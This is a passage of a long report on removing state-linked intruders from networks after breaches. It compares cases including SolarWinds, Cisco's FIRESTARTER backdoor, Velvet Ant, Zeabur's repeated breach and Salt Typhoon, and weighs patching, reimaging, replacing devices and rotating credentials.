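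### Organisations that can't go offline

Few hospitals, banks or online shops could disconnect for three to five days, and CISA anticipated this. Its guidance lets an organisation leave uncompromised machines connected if it can identify all the compromised internet-connected machines, identities and systems "authoritatively and comprehensively" and take those offline. Taking these offline still disrupts the intruder's command and control.

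But the exception suits organisations that already know exactly where the intruder is. CISA notes in the same answer that when an intruder has stolen credentials throughout a network, their access will often look like normal user activity. The six agencies that couldn't tell what had happened on their networks most needed a full disconnection and would have had no sound basis for a partial one.

An organisation's internal network keeps running when it disconnects from the internet, and CISA wants the computers switched on. The organisation can also choose the date, as OPM did, and arrange for critical functions to continue. This makes disconnection tolerable for an office that can manage without email for a few days, but not for a company whose customers are all online.

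A company in that position could disconnect only the systems it knows to be compromised and accept a higher chance of failure. This may be the right decision if an outage would do more harm than the intruder is likely to. But the company should treat the result as containment until it has better evidence that the intruder is gone, because the intruder may still be connected while the company changes the secrets.

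### Whether the intruder came back

GAO found in January 2022 that CISA's work had provided "a degree of confidence" that the intruder was gone, but that the intruder might still have undiscovered access in agencies and companies. Carolyn Maloney, chair of the House oversight committee, said she was alarmed by this and troubled that agencies had still been removing the intruder six months after its discovery (House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022)).

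There seems to be no public evidence that the SVR returned to any of the nine agencies through a foothold left over from 2020. This is only mildly reassuring, because the logs those agencies had might not have recorded such a return.

The same group later obtained federal correspondence again, this time through Microsoft. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that the group had guessed the password of an old test account and then broken into some corporate email accounts, including those of senior executives. That April, CISA told agencies that the stolen email included their correspondence with Microsoft, and ordered those affected to reset any exposed credentials. As far as anyone has shown, this was a new intrusion and not a failure of the 2021 evictions. However, it put federal credentials at risk through a supplier's network, where no agency could have removed the intruder.

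The intruder had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' build process for Orion, and CISA thought this access had probably put it in a strong position to find other flaws in the code. Removing the malicious code would not fix any such flaws or erase what the intruder had learned, so an agency that reinstalled a clean copy of Orion was accepting that risk.

In December 2024, CISA's Jeff Greene told a conference that four years of upgrades had eliminated the weaknesses the SolarWinds attackers used, according to The Watch's *U.S cyber defenses improved; lessons learned from Solar Winds hack*. This was CISA's assessment of its own work, and a year earlier GAO was still recommending that agencies fully implement the government's logging requirements.

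### From one plan to a tool for writing plans

AR21-134A addresses one intruder and one kind of network. In July 2025, CISA released the Eviction Strategies Tool, which is meant to produce a plan for any intrusion. Jermaine Roebuck, who runs threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built the tool for CISA. A responder enters the investigation's findings, either as codes from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques or in ordinary words. The tool matches them to a database of more than 100 countermeasures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*. CISA says the tool produces a tailored plan within minutes. The double krbtgt reset is one of the countermeasures, listed with its preparation and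 risks.

This should help a small team that has never evicted an intruder, and it might spare them some of the months-long wait for guidance that agencies had in 2021. It won't shorten the scoping, and a plan built from the findings will omit whatever the scoping missed. The 2021 guidance partly made up for poor scoping by having agencies change every password in the directory, even for accounts nobody suspected. A team that uses the new tool to clean up only what it has found could lose that protection.

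## Cisco firewalls and Velvet Ant: malicious code that outlasts patches and ordinary cleaning

CISA's SolarWinds plan had agencies check, reload and restart their network devices. In April 2026, CISA disclosed a backdoor on a Cisco firewall at an unnamed federal civilian agency that could survive much of that process. The backdoor outlasted ordinary restarts and the upgrade that fixed the flaws the intruder had used. A defender who finds such a backdoor has to decide whether cleaning the device is enough or whether to replace it.

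### A backdoor on a federal firewall

The intruder exploited two flaws in the firewall's VPN web server, which lets staff connect remotely. CISA dates the breach to early September 2025, before Cisco released patches, according to Particle.news' *US, UK Warn of ‘Firestarter’ Backdoor on Cisco Firewalls That Survives Patches*. The intruder was still using the backdoor in March 2026.

Security Affairs' *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network* describes two pieces of malware. The intruder first installed LINE VIPER, a tool for working on the device, and then FIRESTARTER, which preserved access to it. In March the intruder used FIRESTARTER to reinstall LINE VIPER. CISA found this after its continuous monitoring detected suspicious activity.

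Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, attributes the backdoor to an intruder it calls UAT-4356. Talos had already linked this intruder to ArcaneDoor, a state-sponsored espionage campaign, reported by Talos in early 2024, against firewalls and similar devices. SecurityWeek's *US Federal Agency’s Cisco Firewall Infected With ‘Firestarter’ Backdoor* calls the campaign China-linked. In 2024, Cisco patched the two flaws used in ArcaneDoor, but a year later the same campaign was exploiting two new ones.

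CISA first responded in September 2025 by issuing Emergency Directive 25-03. It ordered agencies to account for all their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls, collect evidence, disconnect devices that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade the rest. But some agencies upgraded to versions that were still vulnerable, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive 25-03*.

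The search for evidence may also have had a gap. Agencies had to send CISA core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory. AllMind's *V1*, a summary of the updated directive, gives a deadline of 26 September 2025 for ASA hardware but 24 April 2026 for Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. Agencies therefore seem to have had no deadline for copying the memory of Firepower devices, the kind on which CISA found FIRESTARTER, until seven months after the first round.

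### Why the patch left the intruder inside

The patch closed the two flaws but didn't remove code that an intruder had already put on the device. Cisco says the persistence mechanism sits in FXOS, the operating system underneath the firewall software, and survives an upgrade to the releases published in September 2025.

Surviving a restart took a further trick, which Talos describes in detail. In outline:

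1. While the firewall is running, FIRESTARTER lives in the memory of LINA, the firewall's core process. It has deleted its own program file from the disk.
2. When an administrator restarts the device normally, the operating system tells each running program to stop. FIRESTARTER catches that signal and checks that a restart is under way.
3. It then writes a copy of itself to disk under a name that looks like a log file, and edits a list of things the device runs at startup.
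4. When the device starts again, it follows the edited list and runs FIRESTARTER.
5. FIRESTARTER gets back into LINA's memory, restores the original startup list and deletes its program file again.

An administrator who restarted the firewall to remove the malware would therefore have helped it survive. Pulling out the power cord cuts the power before the device can send the signal in step 2, so the malware never saves itself and is lost with the contents of memory. Cisco says that its shutdown, reboot and reload commands don't remove the malware, and that the cord must be pulled out.

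The backdoor produces little detectable activity until the intruder contacts it. It examines requests to the VPN service and runs any code that follows a particular sequence of bytes. It passes other requests to the legitimate software, so the VPN keeps working for staff. The intruder can return at any time without exploiting the old flaws.

This also makes it hard to tell whether a given firewall is infected. Cisco published a command that looks for a process called lina_cs, and at first treated any output as proof of compromise. A week later it added instructions for ruling out false positives, because a legitimate process of the same name sometimes gets stuck. It also warned that the intruder could change the name. Talos called its own list of telltale filenames "somewhat brittle".

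### What CISA, the NCSC and Cisco asked for

CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a joint analysis of FIRESTARTER on 23 April 2026, the day CISA updated its directive. They urged organisations to search disk images and core dumps with the detection rules in the analysis, and to report anything they found. According to Particle.news, US federal agencies had to upload core dumps by 24 April and perform hard resets, which cut the power, by 30 April. AllMind's summary suggests that the resets applied only in some cases. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave cloud providers until 29 April to complete the required actions and report back.

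The order of those deadlines matters because FIRESTARTER exists mainly in memory. An agency that unplugged the device first would have destroyed the best evidence of the intrusion.

Cisco strongly recommended reimaging any device that an organisation suspects is compromised, then upgrading to a newer fixed release. It listed a hard reset, done by cutting the power, only as a stopgap until the owner could reimage. Its main objection was that cutting the power can corrupt the disk and leave a firewall that won't start.

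Cisco says an organisation that confirms a compromise should distrust everything in the device's configuration and regenerate all passwords, certificates and keys. Reimaging alone isn't enough, because a team that wipes a firewall and then loads last month's saved settings may restore an account the intruder created, and would restore any keys the intruder had copied.

Reimaging is also preferable because the CISA and NCSC analysis, which Fixed Intel (2026) reproduces in part, rests on one sample of FIRESTARTER. A version that saved itself to disk earlier, without waiting for a restart, would survive a power cut. Hard resets are a reasonable first move for a government that wants to disrupt a known implant on many firewalls within a week, but they are a weak basis for declaring any single firewall clean.

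Barracuda, which makes email security gateways, went further in 2023 and told customers to replace compromised gateways, whatever patches they had installed. Replacement is expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to know where the malicious code is. Reimaging, which Cisco advised, works only if it overwrites every place the code could be.

Cisco had fairly good grounds for the simpler remedy, because its researchers had worked out how FIRESTARTER persists. WaterISAC noted why this matters: in the same campaign, the intruder had used read-only memory (ROM), the chip that holds a device's startup code, to survive restarts and upgrades on some Cisco devices.

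Cisco isn't the only manufacturer with this problem. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* reported on malware for F5 appliances that control access to an organisation's applications. The security company Sophos found that the malware's installer was built to persist across the device's upgrade images. The malware also hides a web shell in memory and leaves the web server's script files on disk unchanged, so a scan of those files finds nothing wrong. The next section describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders have also put on appliances.

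### Velvet Ant and the unfinished project

Owners can't clean a device they don't know about. Sygnia, an incident response company, met this problem in late 2023, when a large organisation called it in. Its *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence*, published in June 2024, describes an intruder that the company calls Velvet Ant and believes to be linked to China. The intruder had been in the network for about three years and had outlasted several attempts at removal.

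Velvet Ant survived Sygnia's first attempt to remove it. Sygnia scoped the intrusion, carried out its plan and set alerts to catch any re-entry. None went off, so the removal appeared to have worked. But the intruders had moved to servers running Windows Server 2003, which kept few logs and didn't have the organisation's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches machines for signs of attack. There they resumed work with PlugX, a remote access tool they had planted earlier and left dormant for months.

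In a second, bigger cleanup, the team reimaged dozens of machines, retired many of the old servers and blocked hundreds of indicators of compromise. Within days, PlugX was appearing on newly infected machines.

This time the alerts worked, but the new copies of PlugX received their commands from a file server inside the organisation rather than from an outside address, so the traffic looked like ordinary internal traffic. Sygnia put extra monitoring on the file server and found that it was communicating with an F5 load balancer, a device that spreads incoming traffic across several servers.

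Nobody had cleaned the load balancer because it wasn't supposed to be in use. A team had started installing it long before as part of a disaster recovery plan but never finished. Velvet Ant had compromised both of the organisation's F5 appliances, which ran outdated software and faced the internet. Malware on them contacted the intruder's command server once an hour. The defenders had already blocked that server's address at the main corporate firewall, but the block didn't affect the appliances because they weren't behind that firewall.

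Reimaging more Windows machines wouldn't have helped, since Velvet Ant could have kept infecting them from the file server. Sygnia could not work out exactly how the intruder had got into the appliances because the records were too limited. The scoping was incomplete because the responders relied on the organisation's inaccurate picture of what was in its network.

In August 2024, Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Leverages a Zero-Day to Deploy Malware* described how the group next moved to Cisco Nexus switches. Velvet Ant already had administrator passwords for the switches and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the Linux system beneath the interface that administrators see. Owners can't normally access that system, so it is nearly impossible for them to scan it. Velvet Ant deleted its malware from the disk after starting it, so Sygnia had to reconstruct the program from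 the switch's memory.

Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said in Help Net Security's *What the BPFDoor backdoor tells us about attacks on the network edge* (2026) that an organisation that can't check what an appliance is doing has outsourced trust "without outsourcing the accountability". He was discussing a different backdoor, but the point applies to the switches too.

### Three ways through a Linux login

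Sygnia published another Velvet Ant case in June 2026 under the name Operation Highland. The intruder had taken over the software that checks logins on Linux servers in an isolated part of a large organisation's network. The earliest traces dated from 2016. The isolated part had no direct internet connection. According to *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade* (Toulas, 2026), the intruder reached it through an ordinary-looking web request to a public server. That server passed the request to a second server inside the organisation, which then opened a connection into the isolated part.

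A Linux server typically relies on two pieces of software when an administrator logs in from another machine. OpenSSH handles the connection. PAM, a set of authentication modules, checks the password. OpenSSH can also admit someone without a password if they hold a private key that matches an entry in a file called authorized_keys. Velvet Ant had tampered with all three, as Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* describes:

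- **PAM.** The altered modules accepted a secret password. Some also recorded the names and passwords of everyone who logged in. Sygnia found nine versions.
- **OpenSSH.** The altered programs captured passwords from incoming and outgoing connections and logged the commands that administrators typed.
- **Keys.** The intruder added its own entries to authorized_keys, which let it in without any password.

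Having three layers meant that a defender who found one would probably believe they had found the problem. It also meant that a partial cleanup achieved very little. Suppose the defenders change every password as well as doing what is in the left-hand column:

| What the defenders remove | What the intruder still has |
|---|---|
| Altered PAM modules | Its own keys, plus new passwords that OpenSSH records |
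| Altered OpenSSH programs | Its own keys, the secret PAM password, plus new passwords that PAM records |
| Planted keys | The secret PAM password, plus new passwords that both layers record |
| PAM and OpenSSH | Its own keys |
| OpenSSH and keys | The secret PAM password, plus new passwords that PAM records |
| PAM and keys | New passwords that OpenSSH records, plus a backdoor in one older version |

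The fourth row is the easiest to get wrong. Both programs are now genuine, so comparing them with the official versions would show no difference. But OpenSSH still admits anyone whose key is on the list, so the defenders have to find out who owns each key.

The Hacker News (2026) advises removing the backdoor before resetting passwords, the same order that CISA mostly followed in its SolarWinds plan.

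Backups probably weren't much help, since a clean one would have to be about ten years old.

### Replacing the lock while people are using the door

Administrators log in through the same programs that let Velvet Ant in. If a team installs a PAM module that doesn't fit a server's version of Linux, the server may reject every login, even the team's. A faulty OpenSSH cuts off remote access. Sygnia warned that a wrong package, an incompatible program or a missing component "can completely lock administrators out of a host". In critical infrastructure, trying to remove the intruder could then cause the outage the team wanted to prevent.

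Two features of this network made mistakes more likely. The servers ran several distributions and versions of Linux, so no single replacement package would suit them all. Most also had no internet access, so administrators couldn't download clean packages from the usual sources or fetch a missing component when an installation failed.

Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, and Help Net Security describe how Sygnia went about it. Put together, the work ran roughly as follows:

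1. Build a laboratory copy of the environment and rehearse the recovery there.
2. Profile each server, to establish which replacement components it needs.
3. Adapt the packages to each version of Linux and test them before they go anywhere near a working system.
4. Prepare a way back for each kind of failure the team can foresee.
5. Replace the components, and check at once that remote access and logins still work.

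According to Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, the laboratory reproduced the whole infrastructure, and the team tested each recovery step offline. The intruder may keep its access during this preparation, so the defenders accept more weeks of spying in return for a smaller chance of breaking critical systems. After up to ten years of spying, this seems like a good trade, unless the intruder is about to do something destructive.

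The quickest way to restore service on a server that rejects all logins is to put the old files back, but those files contain the backdoor, so the intruder regains access too. A team that rolls back this way should keep the server isolated until a second attempt to replace the files succeeds. A better fallback is another clean version that the team has already tested.

### Whether the two accounts concern the same victim

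The organisation targeted in Operation Highland is probably not the 2024 victim, though nobody outside Sygnia and its clients can confirm this. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* notes that Sygnia hasn't disclosed the organisation's name or sector, and Sygnia didn't name the 2024 victim either. The Hacker News treats the F5 intrusion as a separate case, and Mitchell reports that Sygnia has tracked the group in several investigations.

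The best evidence that the two intrusions had different victims is Sygnia's description of Operation Highland as a "near-decade of undetected presence". That description would be odd if Sygnia had fought the same intruder at the same organisation in late 2023. The Cisco switches, however, probably belong to the first victim, because Sygnia presents them as a continuation of the same multi-year intrusion.

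The answer affects how to interpret the 2024 cleanup. If the victim was the same, Velvet Ant had another foothold in the login software throughout that cleanup, and the intrusion lasted at least twice as long as Sygnia thought at the time. If the victims were different, the group ran a second long operation unnoticed while researchers were publishing its methods. Either way, public records of the group are well out of date. MITRE's *Velvet Ant* (2025), last modified in July 2026, still dates the group's activity to "at least 2021".

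### Patching, reimaging or replacing

For a single compromised device, the options compare like this:

| Action | What it removes | What it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The flaw the intruder used | Malicious code, stolen passwords and keys, added accounts | A short interruption |
| Cut the power | Code that exists only in memory | The flaw, code saved on disk, stolen passwords and keys | Lost evidence, possible disk damage |
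| Reimage and patch | The flaw, and code in everything the reimage overwrites | Code in deeper firmware, stolen secrets, bad settings restored from a backup | An outage, and hours of work on the configuration |
| Replace the device | All code on the old device, including its firmware | Stolen secrets, bad settings copied across, footholds elsewhere | New equipment, delivery time and an outage |

Every defender should patch, but a patch is enough on its own only if no intruder got in first. In the Cisco case, the break-in came before the patch existed, so prompt patching would not have prevented it. Agencies needed separate evidence of what had happened on the device before they upgraded it.

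I'd choose between reimaging and replacing a device mainly by whether the cleaning depends on software that the intruder may control. FIRESTARTER survived upgrades because the base system underneath carried it from one restart to the next. A full reimage from a trusted copy is much better than an upgrade, and is probably sufficient for this implant. Replacement makes sense if the code may be in firmware that a reimage doesn't touch, or if the manufacturer can't say where the code is. Nelson and colleagues take a similar view of highly sophisticated intruders whose methods remain partly unknown.

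Cost affects the decision to rebuild much more for a large network than for a single firewall. An organisation with a spare firewall can rebuild one while the other carries the traffic. The Operation Highland victim couldn't simply replace its critical Linux servers, so it had to pay for weeks of careful testing.

Some equipment can be retired instead of cleaned or replaced. CISA told agencies to disconnect firewalls that Cisco no longer supported, and Sygnia's client retired many of its old Windows servers. The F5 load balancer from the abandoned recovery project should have been switched off years earlier. That would have taken almost no effort, but somebody first had to know it was still running.

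## Three intruders who came back after a cleanup in 2025 and 2026

Velvet Ant survived its first eviction by moving to old servers that nobody was monitoring. Other intruders have since got back in by different routes. VerdantBamboo, an espionage group linked to China, logged in to a victim's firewall with stolen administrator credentials, and had also broken into the company that ran the victim's IT. The cloud platform Zeabur suffered two breaches in seven weeks, and the second may have relied on credentials stolen in the first. FamousSparrow attacked an Azerbaijani energy company three times through the same mail server.

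These cases can't show how often cleanups fail. Volexity and Bitdefender, the security companies that reported on VerdantBamboo and FamousSparrow, sell protection against such intruders and choose which investigations to publish. Zeabur had to go public because its customers needed to replace their passwords. Victims have little reason to announce that they removed an intruder for good, and they can't report a return they haven't noticed.

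### VerdantBamboo: back in through the firewall

Google calls this group UNC5221 and CrowdStrike calls it Warp Panda. Its main tool is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for appliances. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that intruders were using the backdoor to keep long-term access to American organisations, including law firms and software companies.

According to VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*, the backdoor can run commands, browse files and relay network traffic. Relaying is especially useful because the intruder can reach other machines through the infected appliance, which those machines already recognize.

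Volexity found VerdantBamboo in September 2025 while responding to an incident at an unnamed organisation. The group had installed BRICKSTORM on the victim's Egnyte Storage Sync system, which keeps local copies of files stored in the cloud. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group had periodically reached that system from addresses the victim's VPN gives to remote users. The connections would therefore have looked like those of staff working from home.

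To take full control of the system, the group exploited a flaw that gives administrator rights to someone who can already run commands with fewer rights. Egnyte fixed the flaw in March 2026, about six months after Volexity found the intrusion. During those months, a customer who wiped the system and reinstalled the current version would probably have reinstalled the flaw too.

SecuriTricks' *VerdantBamboo* (2026), a summary of Volexity's report, puts the length of the whole intrusion at 18 months. The part that matters for the cleanup went roughly like this:

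1. Investigators found BRICKSTORM on the storage system, along with AGENTPSD, a second implant that the group kept as a fallback.
2. They also found a version of BRICKSTORM on a firewall belonging to the victim's managed service provider, a company that runs IT systems for other organisations.
3. The victim carried out its first cleanup.
4. VerdantBamboo used stolen administrator credentials to log in to the victim's firewall, which was exposed to the internet.
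5. It set up a web-based VPN on the firewall and came back into the network through it.
6. It installed PLENET, a backdoor that nobody had documented before, on a Synology storage device.

The return would have been hard to spot with the evidence from the first cleanup. A VPN is an ordinary feature of a firewall, so a scan for malicious code would not flag one that an intruder had set up. To find it, administrators would have to compare the firewall's settings with a record of what they had configured themselves. PLENET was a different program on a different device, so a search for traces of BRICKSTORM could easily have missed it too.

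The stolen login was the foothold that survived. No search of the victim's network could have found the intruder's copy, but the victim could have changed every administrator password on the firewall and blocked administrator logins to it from the internet. Either measure would probably have stopped step 4, provided that the intruder couldn't steal the new password.

### When the provider is compromised too

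That proviso matters because managed service providers often hold the administrator passwords for their customers' firewalls. Suppose a victim resets its firewall password in the morning and sends the new one to its provider, whose staff save it in their password store. An intruder inside the provider's network may be able to read it by the afternoon, so even a correctly done reset may protect the victim for only a few hours.

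If VerdantBamboo took the firewall credentials from the victim's own systems, one thorough rotation would have closed that route. If it took them from the provider, rotation would have worked only after somebody had cleaned the provider's network, which the victim could request but not do itself.

OPM had much the same problem with its contractor KeyPoint in 2014. A customer has a few ways to deal with a compromised provider, all of them awkward:

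- **Cut the connection.** This takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the provider's honesty or skill. But the customer loses the people who run its network in the middle of an incident, when it most needs them.
- **Clean both networks at the same time.** This is the only option that removes the intruder from both places. The provider has to agree and pay for its share, and the work may disrupt its other customers.
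- **Keep the connection but narrow it.** The customer can give the provider new accounts that work only for a scheduled task, from one dedicated machine, with someone watching. The intruder may still get through during those sessions.

Narrowing the connection is only containment, but it is probably the realistic choice for a small organisation with no IT staff of its own.

To close the known routes after VerdantBamboo returned, the victim had to remove the VPN that the intruder had configured, replace the firewall's credentials and take its login page off the internet. It also had to wipe the Synology device and check any other appliance that security software didn't cover. The victim could do all of this itself, but the provider's firewall also needed cleaning, which the victim could not do.

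### Zeabur: the keys that stayed valid

Zeabur hosts applications for its customers, many of whom build software mainly by instructing AI tools. Customers store passwords and keys for other services in settings called environment variables, which their applications read at startup. An intruder who can read Zeabur's database can therefore collect working credentials for thousands of other systems.

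The company's founder, Lin (2026), in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, gives an unusually detailed account of the first breach. The attacker picked up a more powerful credential at almost every step on 27 August (times are in UTC):

1. A customer had installed NextChat, a chat application, on a group of servers that many customers shared. The attacker exploited a flaw in it to run commands there.
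2. The attacker connected over the internal network to a cache of routing information, which also held old Zeabur API keys. They tested the keys in bulk, and one belonged to a team administrator. Its first recorded use was at 02:36.
3. With that key, the attacker read the settings of an internal management service. These included the master key to Zeabur's account at Amazon Web Services, which the attacker was using by 05:46.
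4. The attacker then took control of Zeabur's shared servers in Tokyo. A routine maintenance job there had a private connection to the main database and a password for it. The first recorded intrusion in the database was at 07:54, and bulk reading of customers' variables began at 11:52.

Zeabur was already retiring both the shared servers and the old API keys, but they still worked well enough for an intruder to use.

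Zeabur's monitoring didn't catch any of this. The company learned of the breach at 02:34 on 28 August, 24 hours after the attacker's first recorded request, when someone reported that an API key was being abused. Zeabur then misjudged how much the attacker had taken and had to send customers a second notice eight hours after the first.

The cleanup looked thorough on paper. Lin writes that Zeabur "disabled or rotated every internal administrative key, database password, and cache password". It also stopped accepting the old type of API key, replaced the shared servers and cut their connection to the database. On 4 September, Zeabur (2026) announced that the affected systems were secure and that it had seen no further suspicious activity. This was weak evidence, since a week earlier Zeabur had failed to notice an attacker reading its customers' passwords for hours. (It had added new alerts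 in the meantime, which should have helped somewhat.)

The second breach came on 14 and 15 October. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) gives the totals from Zeabur's preliminary investigation: 321,810 accounts, more than 3.2 million environment variables, and confirmed logins, with full control, to 101 dedicated servers belonging to 92 customers. The attacker used long-lived administrator credentials that Zeabur stored as plain text. Some of Zeabur's management pages were also open to the internet.

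Joseph Perry, a researcher at the security company Arcova, told Cybernews that Zeabur had apparently failed to replace some administrator credentials after August. These included tokens that had been valid since January 2024 and had no expiry date. If he's right, Lin was wrong to say that Zeabur had replaced "every" credential. The most likely explanation is that Zeabur replaced every credential on its list, but the list was incomplete.

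Whether the same intruder came back is less certain. Zeabur said the attacker may have obtained the credentials during the August breach, and Perry noted that nobody had confirmed this. The August attacker had certainly read the kind of internal settings that hold such credentials. But an unrelated attacker could also have found a way in, because management pages were open to the internet and administrator credentials were in plain text. Replacing the old tokens in August would have made them useless to either attacker.

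### Searching for intruders and listing keys

Zeabur needed a complete list of the credentials its systems would accept. A better search for the intruder might not have helped, because by early September there may have been no malicious code or active session left to find, only copies of tokens on somebody else's computer.

If a system records when it issued each token, the defender can set a cutoff, such as midnight on the day the cleanup finishes, and have the system reject every token issued earlier. The defender then doesn't have to work out which tokens the intruder stole, and even a forgotten token from January 2024 stops working. Automated jobs that rely on old tokens also fail. Zeabur's changes to access controls in the autumn caused similar problems, temporarily disrupting email, GitHub features and the management of environment variables. Given what happened in October, a cutoff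 would probably have been worth more disruption of that kind.

Zeabur couldn't complete the cleanup itself, because the stolen variables included keys to other companies' services, and only the customers could cancel those keys. Lin asked them to replace every working key that had ever been in a Zeabur variable, even if the notices didn't list it.

For its customers, Zeabur was the compromised supplier. A customer who followed the advice in August, created new keys and saved them in Zeabur again may have lost the new ones in October. After the second breach, Zeabur told customers to replace everything again, including anything they had replaced after the first. Customers who had moved their keys elsewhere in September presumably fared best.

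As one of its improvements, Zeabur had let customers with dedicated servers keep variables on those servers instead of in the central database. This would have protected those variables from someone who could read only the database, but the October attacker entered 101 servers with full control and could have read any variables kept there.

On 19 October Zeabur announced that it would close by the end of the year. Lin said the platform had become hard to maintain as the company changed direction, and that the two incidents had made its security and operational shortcomings clearer.

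### Four credentials out of thousands

Zeabur listed only seven employees on its website, but Cloudflare, a large security company, made the same mistake. Cloudflare's *2023 年感恩節安全事件* describes a break-in around Thanksgiving 2023, starting with an October breach at Okta, a supplier that handles logins for other companies. The Okta breach exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced all but four of them, an access token and three service accounts, because staff wrongly believed those four were unused.

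Even if there were only 2,000 credentials in total, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of them. The intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November and was reading Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports a day later. On 16 November, they used one of the service accounts to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, which would let them keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. Some of the documents they opened were about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

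Staff had drawn the wrong conclusion from their belief that nothing used the four credentials. Cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing, so it should be among the first to go. If the belief is wrong, something stops working and the defenders learn what the credential was for.

Cloudflare detected the intruder on 23 November and ended their access the next day. Its second response didn't depend on anyone judging which credentials mattered:

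- It replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all.
- It examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder.
- It reimaged and restarted every machine in its global network.
- It sent equipment from an unopened data centre in São Paulo back to the manufacturers, because the intruder had tried to get into a server there. The manufacturers found nothing, and Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

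Most of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on this and related tasks until 5 January. CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Few companies could mount such a response, and it may have been excessive for an intruder who had had access for only ten days. But it meant that Cloudflare no longer had to judge each credential correctly, which it had failed to do in its first response.

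Credential rotation can also fail because of timing. *UPSIDER、開発者端末の侵害による不正アクセス・サービス一時停止 最終報告書を公表* (石川, 2026) describes how UPSIDER, a Japanese company that issues corporate payment cards, quickly replaced leaked credentials but still lost others. On 24 March 2026, a developer ran an open-source package that contained malicious code. The next day, UPSIDER learned that some credentials had leaked and replaced them. On 31 March, it detected signs that someone had stolen different credentials from inside its systems. Early the next morning, an automatic safeguard shut down its servers, stopping card payments for almost nine hours.

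According to its published timeline, UPSIDER isolated the affected devices on 1 April, a week after it first replaced keys. 石川 points out that the company's report doesn't establish whether the attacker spent those days exploring through the developer's machine. If so, UPSIDER was replacing keys while the attacker could still steal from that machine. CISA's SolarWinds plan avoided this by having agencies clean machines before most password changes.

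Some teams don't rotate credentials at all. Chatwoot, which makes customer support software, patched a flaw in the publishing system behind its blog but left credentials in place that an attacker might already have copied. An attacker with an API key added spam links to its posts between May and September 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *Incident Report*, says the blog's server held no customer data, so the harm was small.

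### FamousSparrow: the same server three times

Bitdefender reported that FamousSparrow attacked an energy company in Azerbaijan in three waves between December 2025 and February 2026. The group entered through the same mail server each time, with different malware.

Traces of the December programs would have been little help in finding the different programs used a month later, so the server, which stayed the same, was the better clue.

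Returning through one server can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which of them is true:

| What let the intruder back in | What closes it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the mail software | Patching the flaw | Reimaging with the same vulnerable version |
| A web shell left on the server | Reimaging from a trusted copy | Patching alone |
| A stolen password or key | Rotating credentials | Patching and reimaging |

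A company that isn't sure which explanation is right can do all three: rebuild the server offline, patch it, then change the credentials and reconnect it. This disrupts email for a day or two, but it is much less damaging than a third intrusion.

A better search of the victim's own network would have been more likely to prevent this return than the others described here. The company controlled the mail server, which was the obvious place to look after the first wave. After December, it could have moved its email to a newly built server and kept the old one offline as evidence. It couldn't reach FamousSparrow's own computers or stop the group from preparing new malware between attempts. It also couldn't hide the server completely, since a mail server has to accept messages from strangers.

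## Salt Typhoon: telephone networks that could not be shown to be clean

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into American telephone companies. These companies had far more equipment to check than FamousSparrow's victim, and no single way in to close. FamousSparrow had kept returning through one mail server, so its victim knew where to look. The Salt Typhoon intrusions became public in 2024, and two years later people with access to secret briefings still disagreed about whether the group had left the networks.

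*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. According to The Record, the group stole vast amounts of data on where, when and with whom people communicated, and in some cases intercepted audio and text. Its targets included officials from both presidential campaigns.

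### No date for full removal

On 3 December 2024, officials from CISA and the FBI told reporters that the intruders were still in the networks. Jeff Greene of CISA said it would be "impossible for us to predict a time frame" for full eviction, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks*. The government had been investigating since the spring but still didn't know how far the intrusions reached.

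Greene said each victim was unique. After SolarWinds, CISA could write one plan for many agencies because they had installed the same tampered product and mostly used the same kind of directory. Salt Typhoon had entered the carriers in different ways and reached different depths in their networks, so each carrier needed its own plan. A telephone company also cannot disconnect for three to five days, as CISA had asked agencies to do. Ambulance and fire crews, for example, rely on FirstNet, a network AT&T runs for them.

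The US and several allied governments published advice for carriers that day. Some of it was very basic. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) lists logging network activity, keeping an inventory of every device and changing default passwords. Greene expected the measures to make the intruders' activities much harder to continue and, in some cases, to limit their access, which is containment by the definitions used for the earlier cases. He did not expect the intruders to stay away once the carriers had removed them, according to Fortune (2024).

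Nobody had decided whether the carriers would need new equipment. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Intelligence Committee, thought removing the group would mean replacing thousands of old routers and switches, according to APH Networks' *AT&T, Verizon No Longer Detecting 'Salt Typhoon' Activity on Their Networks*.

### What the carriers claimed

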